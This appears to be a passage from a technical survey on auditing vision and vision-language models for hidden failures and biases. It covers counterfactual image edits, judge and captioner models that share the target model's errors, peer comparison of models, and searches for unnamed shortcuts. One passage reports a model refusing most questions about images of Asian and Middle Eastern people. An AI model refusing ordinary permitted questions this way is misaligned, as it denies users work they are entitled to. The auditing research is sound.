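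Some failures occur only when the image and the question both change. To identify them, Duan and colleagues compare four inputs: the original, one with only the image changed, one with only the question changed, and one with both changed. They attribute a failure to the combination only if the model answers the first three correctly and the last one wrongly. All four images have passed through the same editing model, so damage from that model can't be mistaken for an effect of the change.

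The same four inputs can show whether the changes interact or merely add up. Let $\eta$ be the model's margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong answer it eventually gives. If the two effects simply add up, the margin with both changes should be

$$\tilde\eta_{\text{both}}=\eta_{\text{image}}+\eta_{\text{question}}-\eta_{\text{original}}$$

Suppose the original margin is 5 and each change alone reduces it to 2. The predicted margin for both changes together is 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, so the two separate weaknesses are enough to explain a wrong answer. If each change alone left a margin of 3, the predicted margin would be +1, and a wrong answer would point to an interaction. Only 16.5% of the joint failures with available scores were interactions. An auditor could use the same design to test whether a classifier fails on schnauzer sleds at dusk because of the dogs,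 the light or both.

Concept bottleneck models allow a test of cause without editing the image, because an auditor can change a predicted concept inside the model and see whether the label changes. Konforti and colleagues use this to select the concepts behind a model's errors. If the model gives concept $i$ a probability $\hat c_i$, they score it by

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

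where $D$ measures how far the predicted label probabilities move when the concept is switched off or on. The score is direct evidence that the concept influences the label.

The weights favour concepts with predicted probabilities near 0.5. Suppose a model wrongly gives "dark skin" a probability of 0.99, and switching the concept off would change the label probabilities by $D=2$. That change has a weight of only 0.01, so it adds 0.02 to the score. A concept with a probability of 0.5 and a change of 0.2 in either direction would score 0.2, ten times as much. The score can therefore be low for a high-probability mistake that caused the error. Where the dataset records the true concepts, an auditor can avoid this problem by setting each one to its true value and checking whether the label becomes correct.

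## When the auditing models share the errors of the model they audit

Testing a description on new images protects an audit against chance, but not against an auditing model that misjudges the same images as the target model. Suppose a target model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about dog-sled photographs, such as "Are the dogs huskies?", and gets 200 wrong. A judge model answers the same questions, gets 100 wrong, and flags every answer that differs from its own. What the audit finds then depends on where the judge's errors fall:

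| | Judge's errors unrelated to the target's | Judge's errors all on images the target gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 180 | 100 |
| Failures missed | 20 | 100 |
| Correct answers flagged by mistake | 80 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are real failures | 69% | 100% |

Both judges are 90% accurate, but the second misses five times as many failures, and anyone who checked only the flagged answers would think it the better judge. An auditing model is therefore most misleading when its errors depend on the same image features as the target model's, for example when both treat snow as a sign of huskies. Collecting more images can average out the noise from unrelated errors, but it doesn't remove the bias from shared ones.

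### Why a biased captioner can still point the right way

Many audits report a difference between two groups of images, so a bias that affects both groups equally largely cancels out. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof based on this idea. Its method audits image search, in which an image-text model such as CLIP ranks images by how well they match a query. This task has no correct answers, so the method looks for attributes that are more or less common among the top results than in the whole set, rather than for errors.

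A captioner describes every image, and a language model extracts short phrases from the captions, such as "brick wall" or "young man". Clustering merges phrases with the same meaning, such as "tv" and "television". For each phrase, the method takes the share of top results whose captions mention it and subtracts the corresponding share for the whole set. The researchers generally report differences of at least five percentage points whose 95% confidence interval, based on 1,000 random resamplings, excludes zero.

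Suppose the query is "dog sled" and the phrase is "husky". Let $p$ be the true share of images that show a husky. The captioner's hit rate $\alpha$ is the probability that it mentions a husky when there is one, and its false-mention rate $\beta$ is the probability that it mentions one when there is none. The expected share of captions that mention a husky is

$$q=\alpha p+\beta(1-p)=\beta+(\alpha-\beta)\,p$$

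Writing this once for the top results and once for all images, and subtracting, removes the first $\beta$:

$$q_{\text{top}}-q_{\text{all}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,(p_{\text{top}}-p_{\text{all}})$$

A captioner that misses many huskies, or mentions some that aren't there, therefore shrinks the difference but keeps its sign, as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. With a hit rate $\alpha$ of 90% and a false-mention rate $\beta$ of 10%, a true fall from 30% to 20% appears in the captions as a fall from 34% to 26%. The observed difference is 8 points, or 0.8 times the true 10.

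Parent and colleagues also limit the effect of chance. With probability $1-\delta$, the observed difference lies within

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1k+\tfrac1n\right)\ln\tfrac4\delta}$$

of its expected value, where $k$ is the number of top results and $n$ the size of the whole set. For the top 100 of 2,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 15 points, so the guarantee covers only large differences. It is a worst-case bound, however, and the resampling intervals can be much narrower.

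### What the SPELUNKA experiments found

In the most convincing experiment, Parent and colleagues introduced a bias by turning a random half of a set of television photographs grey, then used CLIP to search for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million searches, and the method ranked "black-and-white" as the most biased attribute. When they removed the black-and-white direction from the query's embedding, grey images became about as common in the top results as in the whole set.

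In a search for "person" among face photographs, 20 phrases shifted by more than five points in at least one target model. AIMv2 over-represented Asian women by 18.7 points and smiling people by 12.3. On a second collection of faces, 14 of 15 such differences had the same sign. Parent and colleagues take this as evidence that the biases belong to the target models rather than to one dataset. But a captioner's systematic errors would also recur across datasets, so the agreement does not rule out a captioning error.

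Comparing captions with existing labels tests the captioner more directly. For types of jewellery in a fashion catalogue and happy expressions in photographs of people, the frequencies from captions closely followed the true ones. Three captioners (BLIP, LLaVA and Qwen3-VL) gave similar results. This is good evidence that captioners are accurate for those attributes, although a ring in a catalogue photograph has little around it that could mislead them.

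The main result is an average AUC of 0.93 for predicting whether an image is in the top 5% of results, given its similarity to 16 of the phrases the method found. A version of Domino adapted for this task averaged 0.79. The similarities appear to come from the same CLIP model that produced the ranking. If so, the test measures how well some CLIP scores predict another, and a wrong caption would hardly affect the AUC.

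### Where the proof can fail

The subtraction works only if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in both groups. The target model ranks images by features it associates with the query, so the top results are not a random sample. If those features also affect the captioner, its error rates will differ between the groups.

Suppose the target model ranks snowy scenes highly for "dog sled", and the captioner tends to call any dog in snow a husky. Its false-mention rate could then be 10% over the whole set but 40% among the top results:

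| | All images | Top results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that show a husky | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| False-mention rate | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Captions that mention a husky | 34% | 50% | +16 points |

The figure for all images is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34%, and the figure for the top results is 0.9 × 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 50%. The audit would report that the target model favours huskies, although huskies are actually less common among its top results. When the hit rates are equal, the general formula is

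$$q_{\text{top}}-q_{\text{all}}=(\alpha-\beta_{\text{all}})(p_{\text{top}}-p_{\text{all}})+(\beta_{\text{top}}-\beta_{\text{all}})(1-p_{\text{top}})$$

The first term is the −8 points that the proof predicts, and the second adds 24 points. In this example, the sign reverses when the false-mention rate among the top results exceeds 20%. A larger dataset would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

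*SpurLens* (2025) tested vision-language models on images that did not contain a given object and found that they reported the object significantly more often when the image contained something that usually accompanies it. For a LLaVA model and the object "bird", the most influential cue was a feeder. If a target model also ranks pictures of feeders highly for "bird", captions from a model with this bias could greatly overstate how many of the top results contain birds.

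### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

The clearest evidence of shared errors comes from altered pictures of familiar things. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fifth leg to dogs, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and an extra row to a chessboard. They asked five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic neutral questions about the pictures, such as how many legs the animal has. All five models scored 100% on unaltered pictures, but they averaged 17% on the altered ones, and the best model reached 20%.

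The models also tended to give the same wrong answer. About 76% of all answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted from common knowledge, such as four legs for a dog. These made up roughly nine in ten errors. If two models each give the predicted answer on 76% of images, both must give it on at least 52%. A judge from this group would often accept "four legs" for a five-legged dog because it would have given that answer itself.

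Image backgrounds are part of the cause, since accuracy rose by 21 points when Vo and colleagues masked them out. The five models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the problem is not limited to them. In Ding and colleagues' axle-counting test, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy halved on edited vehicles.

This kind of error is especially likely with counterfactual images. They are designed to break a familiar association, and an auditing model that relies on it may describe the image as if the association still held.

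Some judges hardly use the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. GPT-4o agreed with human choices 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six models and two benchmarks, the image never added as much as five points. The judges tended to choose the more informative answer, and their accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower when that answer was wrong than when it was right.

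In some of these cases, the judge model answered correctly when asked the question directly, so it could read the image, but it still favored a detailed guess when judging. A target model that guesses from what is usual and a judge that favors plausible detail can therefore agree without either using the image. Most of the judges that Zou and colleagues tested are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

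Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, examined newer judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. They planted more than 4,000 errors in answers about images and in generated images, and people checked each one. With a plain prompt, the judges failed to react to these shares of the errors:

| Method of judging | Errors in text answers | Errors in generated images |
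|---|---|---|
| Score one output at a time | 32–44% | 46–55% |
| Compare the flawed output with the original | 13–23% | 32–36% |

Even these figures may overstate how well judges that score one output at a time detect errors, because any change in score counts as a reaction to the error. Gemini's score changed for 68% of the text answers with a real error, but also for 57% of those with a change that annotators considered harmless. Judges detect real errors more easily when they compare two outputs, but they then usually pick a winner even when both outputs are equally good.

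The four judges found errors that violate physics or common sense, such as a shadow pointing towards the light, the hardest to notice in generated images. This weakness is worrying in an audit that relies on edited pictures. The published averages show that blind spots are common, but not whether the judges missed the same errors.

### How widely susceptibility varies

Models differ in how much they rely on the same shortcut. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests 194 CLIP-type models. One benchmark, UrbanCars, shows cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The model must classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup, and either the background or the object can be misleading. The paper measures accuracy on the combination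 of car, background and object, out of eight, for which the model is least accurate.

Model size correlated with ordinary ImageNet accuracy (rank correlation 0.68) but hardly at all with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.05). When only size changed, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, although it was higher in nearly half the comparisons. The amount and quality of training data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size.

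This study's worst-group accuracies limit how many errors two models could share, though it does not measure whether they err on the same images. A large CLIP model scored 31.2% on its worst group, so it got 68.8% of those images wrong. A SigLIP model with almost the same ImageNet accuracy scored 86.4% on its own worst group, so it got at most 13.6% of any group wrong. If the SigLIP model judged the CLIP model, it could share at most about 20% (13.6 ÷ 68.8) of the CLIP model's failures in the CLIP model's worst group.

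A poor choice of judge gives a very different result. One SigLIP2 model scored only 34.4% on its worst group. If that was the same group, it and the CLIP model were both wrong on at least 34.4% of the group's images, which is half of the CLIP model's failures there. An auditor could not have predicted this from overall accuracy, since this SigLIP2 model scores 82.3% on ImageNet, within a point of the other two. A model that does well on one test of shortcuts may also do poorly on another. Only six of the 194 models were in the top 20 on both UrbanCars and a test of hair colour in which gender is the misleading clue.

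### CLIP as filter, judge and target

CLIP is used in several auditing roles and is often audited itself, so its biases deserve particular attention. One is that it responds strongly to printed words. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) examined LAION-2B, which contains about two billion captioned images from the web. More than half of the images contained text, and about 30% of caption words also appeared in the picture, allowing for small reading errors.

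Erasing the text from images that contained it lowered the average CLIP similarity between image and caption from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing areas positioned using the text layout of other images lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words. A photograph with "husky" printed on the sled could therefore match "a husky" whatever breed of dog is pulling it. If the target model is a CLIP classifier and the auditor uses CLIP to find or name images, the printed word can mislead both.

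Switching to another CLIP-type model may not solve this. OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of OpenAI's CLIP, has different weights and a different training set, but its training data, LAION-2B, contains only image-caption pairs that the original scored at a similarity of 0.28 or higher. This filter favoured images with printed text that matched their captions. Lin and colleagues found that OpenCLIP responds to printed words even more strongly than the original.

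LANCE uses CLIP both to filter the edited photographs and as one of its four target models. If CLIP's image encoder cannot distinguish schnauzers from huskies, replacing one with the other will barely move the image's embedding in the direction the filter requires, and the filter may discard a good edit. The audit would then miss cases in which CLIP ignores a detail that matters.

The filter could also exaggerate CLIP's weaknesses, because it favours edits to which CLIP responds strongly, and a strong response may be more likely to change the predicted class. CLIP's accuracy fell the most of the four targets', but it also started by far the lowest, so the drop alone does not show that the filter was responsible. Prabhu and colleagues could test this by filtering the same edits with an unrelated model and checking whether CLIP's drop changes more than the others'. This problem matters less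 for the other three targets, whose accuracy also fell.

Bias-to-Text has a similar problem with the CLIP classifier that mistook ants for bees. The classifier made these errors because it placed the ant photographs close to the word "bee". If the same CLIP model also scores the keywords, "bee" will tend to score highly for these photographs whether or not they show bees, so the keyword partly restates the prediction instead of explaining it.

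### When the image generator leans the same way as the target

Li and colleagues ran a rare test in which they controlled how much an auditor's bias overlapped with its target's. The auditor was SAIA, the agent that revises its hypotheses after each experiment, and the target was a tie detector that relied on the wearer being a man. They changed SAIA's image prompts so that "a person" became "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases and "a woman" in the rest. SAIA identified the reliance every time, but it needed more rounds when more of the prompts specified a man.

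The delay occurs because, if nearly every generated person in a tie is a man, the detector scores nearly every image highly and the results give no sign that gender matters. A generator that produced mostly women would expose the weakness quickly. Li and colleagues noticed the same delay with the unmodified generator, which almost always drew a man for "a person wearing a tie". SAIA could avoid the problem by specifying a woman or editing a real photograph, but only after gender becomes one of its hypotheses. The experiment used only one detector, so it shows that this problem can occur but not how often it causes an audit to fail.

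A related problem may explain why SAIA does worse on detectors that reverse a stereotype, such as one that responds more strongly to aprons on men. Li and colleagues think the language model's priors probably narrow the range of hypotheses it generates. The scoring method may also contribute, because a correct description will score poorly if the image generator has trouble drawing men in aprons. Scores still rose with further rounds, so the priors slowed the search but did not stop it.

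### Comparing a model with its peers

One way to avoid relying on a single judge is to compare several models with one another. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) compares six vision-language models on 19 sensitive topics, including ethnic groups, companies and political issues. It collects ten answers from each model for every image and question, then uses a language model to group answers that imply each other.

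The method looks for a model whose answers are unusually uniform and unlike those of its peers. Its suspicion score is

$$S=\frac12\left(1-\frac{H}{\ln k}+m\right)\times\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{JS}(P,\bar P)}{\ln 2}}$$

The first factor measures how uniform the model's answers are. $H$ is the entropy of the answers across the clusters, which is zero when they all fall into one cluster. The number of answers is $k$, and the share in the largest cluster is $m$. The second factor measures how much the model disagrees with its peers. $P$ is the model's distribution over the clusters, and $\bar P$ is the average distribution of its peers. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and $\ln 2$ for distributions that don't overlap. The method flags a case when $S$ is at least 0.6.

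The audit flagged 142 cases, and a majority of four human reviewers confirmed 137 of them. Some involved refusals, which are easy to overlook because they contain no wrong statement to check. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of questions about pictures of Asian people and 49% of questions about pictures of Middle Eastern people, while four of the six models answered nearly everything. To test the method on planted biases, Liao and colleagues trained 15 models to speak negatively about a particular company. The method detected 14 of them and wrongly flagged 2 of 15 other models that had received similar training with neutral answers.

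A skew that all the models share produces no disagreement. All six gave moderately negative answers about government surveillance, and the suspicion scores were low. The formula shows how quickly a shared skew disappears from view. Suppose each model always gives either a skewed answer or a fair one:

| Peers, out of five, that share the skew | Suspicion score of a skewed model | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
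| 0 | 1.00 | yes |
| 1 | 0.78 | yes |
| 2 | 0.63 | yes |
| 3 | 0.49 | no |
| 4 | 0.33 | no |
| 5 | 0.00 | no |

The comparison misses the skew once three of the five peers share it. If all five peers are skewed and the sixth model is fair, the fair model scores 1.00 and is wrongly flagged. On the five-legged dogs, this kind of comparison could flag the one model that counted correctly.

The 96.5% confirmation rate does not rule out shared errors, because reviewers saw only the flagged cases. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many cases the method misses, and describe the method as a way to select cases for review. Planting the same bias in one, two, three or more of the models would show how well the method works as more models share the bias.

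### Ways to reduce shared errors

A difference in family is weak evidence that two models make different errors. The models that counted four legs on five-legged dogs came from three companies. Models within one family can also differ widely. In the study by Sarridis and colleagues, the 15 SigLIP2 models averaged 60% on the worst group of UrbanCars, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The averages for SigLIP2 and SigLIP were only 8 points apart. A model's measured errors on the suspected shortcut are a better basis for choosing it as an auditor than its maker or its overall accuracy.

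Changing the judging procedure can also help. Zou and colleagues had the judge first correct both candidate answers against the image and then compare the originals with the corrected version, which raised accuracy by up to 9.8 points. This works best when the judge can read the image but makes too little use of it. It helps less with the altered logos and animals, where the models answered wrongly even when asked directly.

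Some checks need no language model. Measuring colour in the pixels would identify the grey televisions with certainty, and the pixel comparison by Ding and colleagues confirms that an edit changed the intended region. Vo and colleagues drew their flags and game boards with computer code, so the correct count came from the code rather than a judge. These checks are not affected by a model's expectations about how many legs a dog has. But they cover a narrow range of attributes, and a region that passes the pixel comparison may still contain the wrong object.

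Human labels cover more, as long as people also examine images that the audit did not flag. In the example at the start of this section, 100 randomly chosen unflagged answers would contain about 3 failures if the judge's errors were unrelated to the target's, and about 11 if they were shared. If people checked 100 flagged answers instead, a judge that shared the target's errors would appear to make no mistakes.

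For a caption-based audit, people can measure the captioner's error rates separately in the two groups. In the husky example, about 100 photographs without a husky from the top results and another 100 from the whole set would be enough to detect the difference between false-mention rates of 40% and 10%, which is about five times its standard error. An auditor who also knows the hit rates can recover the true shares from

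$$p=\frac{q-\beta}{\alpha-\beta}$$

This gives (0.50 − 0.40) ÷ (0.90 − 0.40) = 20% for the top results and (0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 30% for all images. If there are only 100 top results, it is simpler for people to look for huskies in all of them and in a random sample of the rest. They need to do this only for the phrases that the audit reports.

Planted failures test the whole chain of models, but their value depends on which failures researchers plant. Grey televisions are an easy case because a captioner is unlikely to confuse greyness with whatever makes a television look expensive. Researchers could make the test harder by planting a failure on an attribute that the auditing models are known to misjudge, and by varying the overlap as Li and colleagues did with the tie detector.

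A benchmark's planted failures should not depend on a model similar to the auditing model. SAIA's benchmark uses SigLIP to decide whether a setting, colour or material is present in an image. A bird detector meant to rely on beaches therefore relies on whatever SigLIP scores as a beach, and an auditing model that makes the same errors as SigLIP would find that reliance more easily than one that recognised beaches correctly.

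## Failures that have no ready description in words

A real failure may not have a name, unlike a planted failure, which always has one because a researcher had to choose it. A target model can depend on any regularity in its training images, including some that a captioner would not mention and a person would not notice.

### Where a pipeline loses the failure

Captions omit some attributes that have ordinary names. *BlueGlass* (2025) found a feature inside the object detector Grounding DINO that responds to hands and influences predictions of "knife" and "cell phone", even when neither object is in the picture. A caption such as "a man standing in a kitchen" would not reveal this shortcut because it doesn't mention hands.

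Other attributes have names that only specialists use. A radiologist easily recognises a left lateral chest X-ray, which is taken from the side, but general captioners such as the one in Bias-to-Text describe these images poorly.

Some failures need a long description or depend on a relation between objects. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) examines vision-language models that raise false alarms about construction workers being struck by machinery. The tags "worker" and "excavator" apply equally to real hazards and false alarms, which differ in where the worker and excavator are.

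The hardest failures to describe depend on something people can't see or name, such as a faint pattern left by a sensor. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. There may be no name for the trace a scanner leaves in the image, even though the scanner itself has one.

The table shows where each attribute would probably get lost:

| Attribute | Captioner | Phrase list | Language-model proposal | Image editor |
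|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands near the object | may omit them | can include "hands" | can suggest them | can add or remove them |
| Left lateral X-ray | lacks the term | needs an expert author | can suggest it for a medical task | can't know what the same patient looks like from the side |
| Worker out of an excavator's reach | may omit the distance | can't express it in single words | can suggest it | must move one object and preserve the rest |
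| Trace of a scanner | can't describe it | has no phrase for the pattern | can suggest "scanner type" but not its appearance | has no instruction to follow |

Even if a language model proposes the right attribute, the failure can be missed when a later step can't recognise that attribute. A language model could suggest "scanner type", for example, but an image-text embedding would probably fail to sort X-rays by scanner. File records can supply the missing information, as they did when LADDER found a dependence on an image-file setting. Benchmarks rarely reveal these missed failures because a closed list like GESD's contains only failures that experts managed to write down.

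Sometimes a pipeline detects a failure but gives it the wrong name. Kim and colleagues ran Bias-to-Text on ordinary ImageNet photographs mixed with artificially corrupted copies. It returned "snow" for images with added snow, but "window" for images with added frost, because a frosted picture looks like a scene behind an icy pane. "Frost" is a common word, so the error came from how the captioner interpreted the image rather than from a lack of vocabulary.

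A developer who took "window" literally would collect photographs of windows or edit windows into existing ones. If the target model did well on them, the developer would reject the hypothesis and miss the real failure. Looking at the misclassified images would prevent this mistake, so an audit should keep them alongside the keyword.

### What models leave out of a description

Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, measured which objects matter most to descriptions by people and by 19 vision-language models. They used an image editor to remove one object at a time from 307 scenes, producing 1,306 edited images. The 227 participants wrote 16,603 usable descriptions, and no participant saw two versions of the same scene.

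For each object $o$, a model described the original five times and the edited image five times. A sentence-embedding model then compared all 25 pairs:

$$\text{saliency}(o)=1-\frac{1}{25}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\cos(d_j,d'_k)$$

Here $d_j$ and $d'_k$ are the embeddings of descriptions of the original and edited images. If removing an object barely changes a model's descriptions, that object's saliency is low. The object with the highest saliency is the critical one.

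The models chose the same critical object as people in 57% to 65% of scenes, while two groups of people agreed with each other in 73%. Random choice would match people in about 25%, so the models were much closer to human agreement than to chance. The models' descriptions depended more than people's did on large, central and visually striking objects, and less on whether a person was present.

In one scene, all 19 models missed the object that mattered most to people, a fishing rod. Without it, people's descriptions changed from fishing equipment to "a bunch of trash". The models' descriptions changed more when the editor removed a white bird, which took up more of the picture. Wen and colleagues identify excessive sensitivity to size as the main reason models differ from people. The evidence is suggestive. The correlation across models had a *p*-value of 0.02, but it was one of four they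 tested, and a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125.

Low saliency doesn't prove that a model omitted the object. It may have mentioned the rod in both versions because of the surrounding equipment. Either error would weaken a caption-based audit by narrowing the gap between the captioner's hit rate and its false-mention rate. If those rates were 40% and 35%, a true difference of 20 percentage points between two groups would appear as one point.

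The study probably misses many omissions that matter to audits, because it excluded backgrounds such as sky, sea and ground, as well as objects that covered more than 30% of the picture. Many known shortcuts, including water in Waterbirds, are backgrounds.

### Searching a generator for an unnamed attribute

A search can avoid captions by looking for any change in an image that alters the target model's answer. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, did this with an image generator that turns a vector into a picture. Earlier work had found that a hyperplane, a flat boundary through the space of these vectors, can separate the values of an attribute such as age (young or old). Moving a vector at right angles to the boundary changes the face it produces from young to old.

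Li and Xu start with an arbitrary hyperplane and generate a series of images by moving across it. If the target model gives the $i$-th of $N$ images a probability $p_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\left(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}|p_{i+1}-p_i|\right)$$

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 change by an average of 0.27 from one to the next, which gives a loss of 1.3. If the probability hardly changes, the loss is much higher. The method adjusts the hyperplane over 1,000 steps to lower the loss. A penalty makes it less likely to return the attribute the classifier is supposed to predict, or any bias the user already knows about.

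Li and Xu tested the method in 480 settings with planted biases, using simple images of toys and shapes. They measured the absolute cosine between the direction it found and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.23 on one dataset and 0.17 on the other, both below the 0.26 or so that a random direction would average in the generators' ten-dimensional space. The method avoided the attribute that the classifier was supposed to predict, with average cosines of 0.10 and 0.13. Li and Xu's main score subtracts this second cosine from the first, so a method can raise its score by avoiding that attribute as well as by finding the planted bias. The cosine may be too harsh a measure if some directions hardly change the image, but these results don't support the claim that the method finds the planted bias accurately.

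For gender classifiers on realistic faces, the vectors had 512 components, so a random direction would score only 0.035 on average. The scores in four settings were 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.28, and only the last is clearly better than chance. The "true" direction was also a guess, based on whichever of four attributes affected the classifier most.

People could often name what the method found. Ten participants looked at series of generated images and said what changed, with the option to answer "cannot tell". In three of the four face settings, their most common answer was either lighting or baldness and hair length, none of which were on the list of known biases. For other classifiers, they mostly named the shade of a cat's fur, whether a tower was the Eiffel Tower, the layout of a conference room and the number of beds in a bedroom. Few auditors would have thought to test the number of beds.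 But some of these changes shifted the classifier's probability only slightly, so they may not produce a failure slice.

Li and Xu's method needs a good generator for each kind of image, and it can find only attributes that the generator can vary. It would also miss a faint sensor pattern in faces, because they shrank the generated faces from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 64 × 64 before showing them to the classifier.

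### Grouping errors by their neighbours

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* instead looks for a group of real images that are close together and hard for the target model. The method links each image to its ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's image embedding, without using any text. It then gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 to maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+\lambda\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij}$$

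where $\ell_i$ is the target model's loss on image $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is one of $i$'s neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first term favours errors and the second favours groups with many internal links. A limit on the total weight keeps the group small, usually 1% or 5% of the data.

With $\lambda=1$, a misclassified image with a loss of 3 and no neighbours in the group adds 3 to the total. An image with a loss of 0.5 adds 8.5 if it has four mutual neighbours in the group, since each link counts in both directions. The method can therefore include images that the target model classifies correctly, which makes it less likely to mistake a handful of errors for a failure slice.

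On the 886 public settings from Domino's benchmark, the new method's ten most typical images belonged to the true slice 47% of the time for correlations (36% for Domino), 61% for rare subclasses (53%) and 61% for corrupted labels (52%). The new method was slower, taking 39 seconds for 3,056 portraits compared with Domino's 1.3 seconds, but that is still a short time.

The researchers also ran it on real classifiers and looked at the groups it returned:

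| Class | What the images shared | Accuracy on group | Accuracy on class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | men | 33.8% | 76.4% |
| Not blond | women in vintage styles | 75.7% | 98.2% |
| Ill, chest X-ray | frontal view | 31.5% | 45.5% |
| Healthy, chest X-ray | left lateral view | 63.3% | 91.0% |

A wordless search can find groups that a dataset's labels don't cover, such as the vintage portraits, a style CelebA has no label for. But the researchers interpreted the groups themselves. In the user study by Johnson and colleagues, three people who saw the same group often described it differently.

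The accuracies in the table were measured on images that were not used in the search. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise members of the group, then used it to pick similar images from a separate test set. Even a group without a name can therefore be checked on new images, as a failure hypothesis must be.

The method still depends on its embedding. CLIP learned from captions, so an attribute that captions never mention may have little effect on which images it places close together. The method does not need a model trained on text, since features from a network trained only on ImageNet labels also produced a coherent, low-accuracy group of blond portraits. But neither embedding is likely to group X-rays by a faint trace left by the scanner.

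### Searching the features inside a model

A target model's internal features may respond to a shortcut even if no caption mentions it. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for such features in a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, which makes its features easier to interpret. For each class, they multiplied each feature's average strength by its weight in the class score and kept the five features with the highest products.

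For each feature, five crowd workers saw the five images that activated it most, heat maps of the relevant regions, and versions of the images altered to strengthen the feature. They judged whether the feature responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, which they could do without naming it precisely. The workers classed 160 of 1,160 features as *spurious*, meaning not part of the main object. Because the search doesn't start from errors, it can find a shortcut even when the model labels every test image correctly.

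Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found 630 spurious features among 5,000, such as human hands for "rhinoceros beetle" and rippling water for "otter". They then ranked the images in each affected class by how strongly they activated the spurious features. All 89 models they tested did worse on low-ranked images, such as otters on land.

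Singla and Feizi warned that heat maps might not reveal attributes such as race or gender, which have no single location in an image. Wang and colleagues partly overcame this by comparing the images that activated a feature most with those that activated it least. In CelebA, which researchers usually use to study gender bias, the two sets differed by race. They infer that a hair-colour classifier would probably fail on blond people with brown skin.

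Newer methods split a network's activity into many patterns, called sparse features, only a few of which are active for any one image. On ecological photographs, *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recovered anatomical structures without part labels, and simple rankings picked out features that matched diagnostic traits. This could help with attributes that only specialists can name, although specialists already knew the traits recovered in the experiment.

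Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for features that strongly influence a class but seldom appear with it in a broad collection of images. In an ImageNet classifier, the search found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Both match shortcuts from earlier work, which is encouraging, but two examples don't show how often the search gives false positives. The search is automatic, but people still have to look at images to interpret the features.

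### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

If people must interpret the evidence, they may overlook a shortcut they aren't expecting, as participants did in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. The shortcuts, planted in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. A model counted as dependent on a shortcut if adding the shortcut to images from other classes changed the prediction to the class linked to it more than 85% of the time.

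Heat maps could highlight the tag when the researchers knew to include it in the test image, but they also did so for models that ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, the similarity to an ideal map of the tag (where 1 means identical) was 0.71 to 0.88 for models that used the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that did not. A highlighted tag was therefore almost no evidence that the model depended on it.

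Another method measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept that the user supplies. When the researchers tested for each of these shortcuts, it detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. The blur was the closest the experiments came to a shortcut that people can't easily see, and all the heat-map methods had trouble with it too.

In the user study, participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut were:

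| Evidence shown | No hint | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made participants less confident in the defective classifier, but without a hint their median confidence never fell below the middle of the scale. Even with a hint, only those who saw concept scores tended to reject the classifier. A search that only shows users more heat maps is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

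*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a common score for different explanation methods and argues that some of these methods may detect unknown shortcuts. The score can show that an explanation contains useful information, but a user still has to notice that information.

### Whether a repair needs a description

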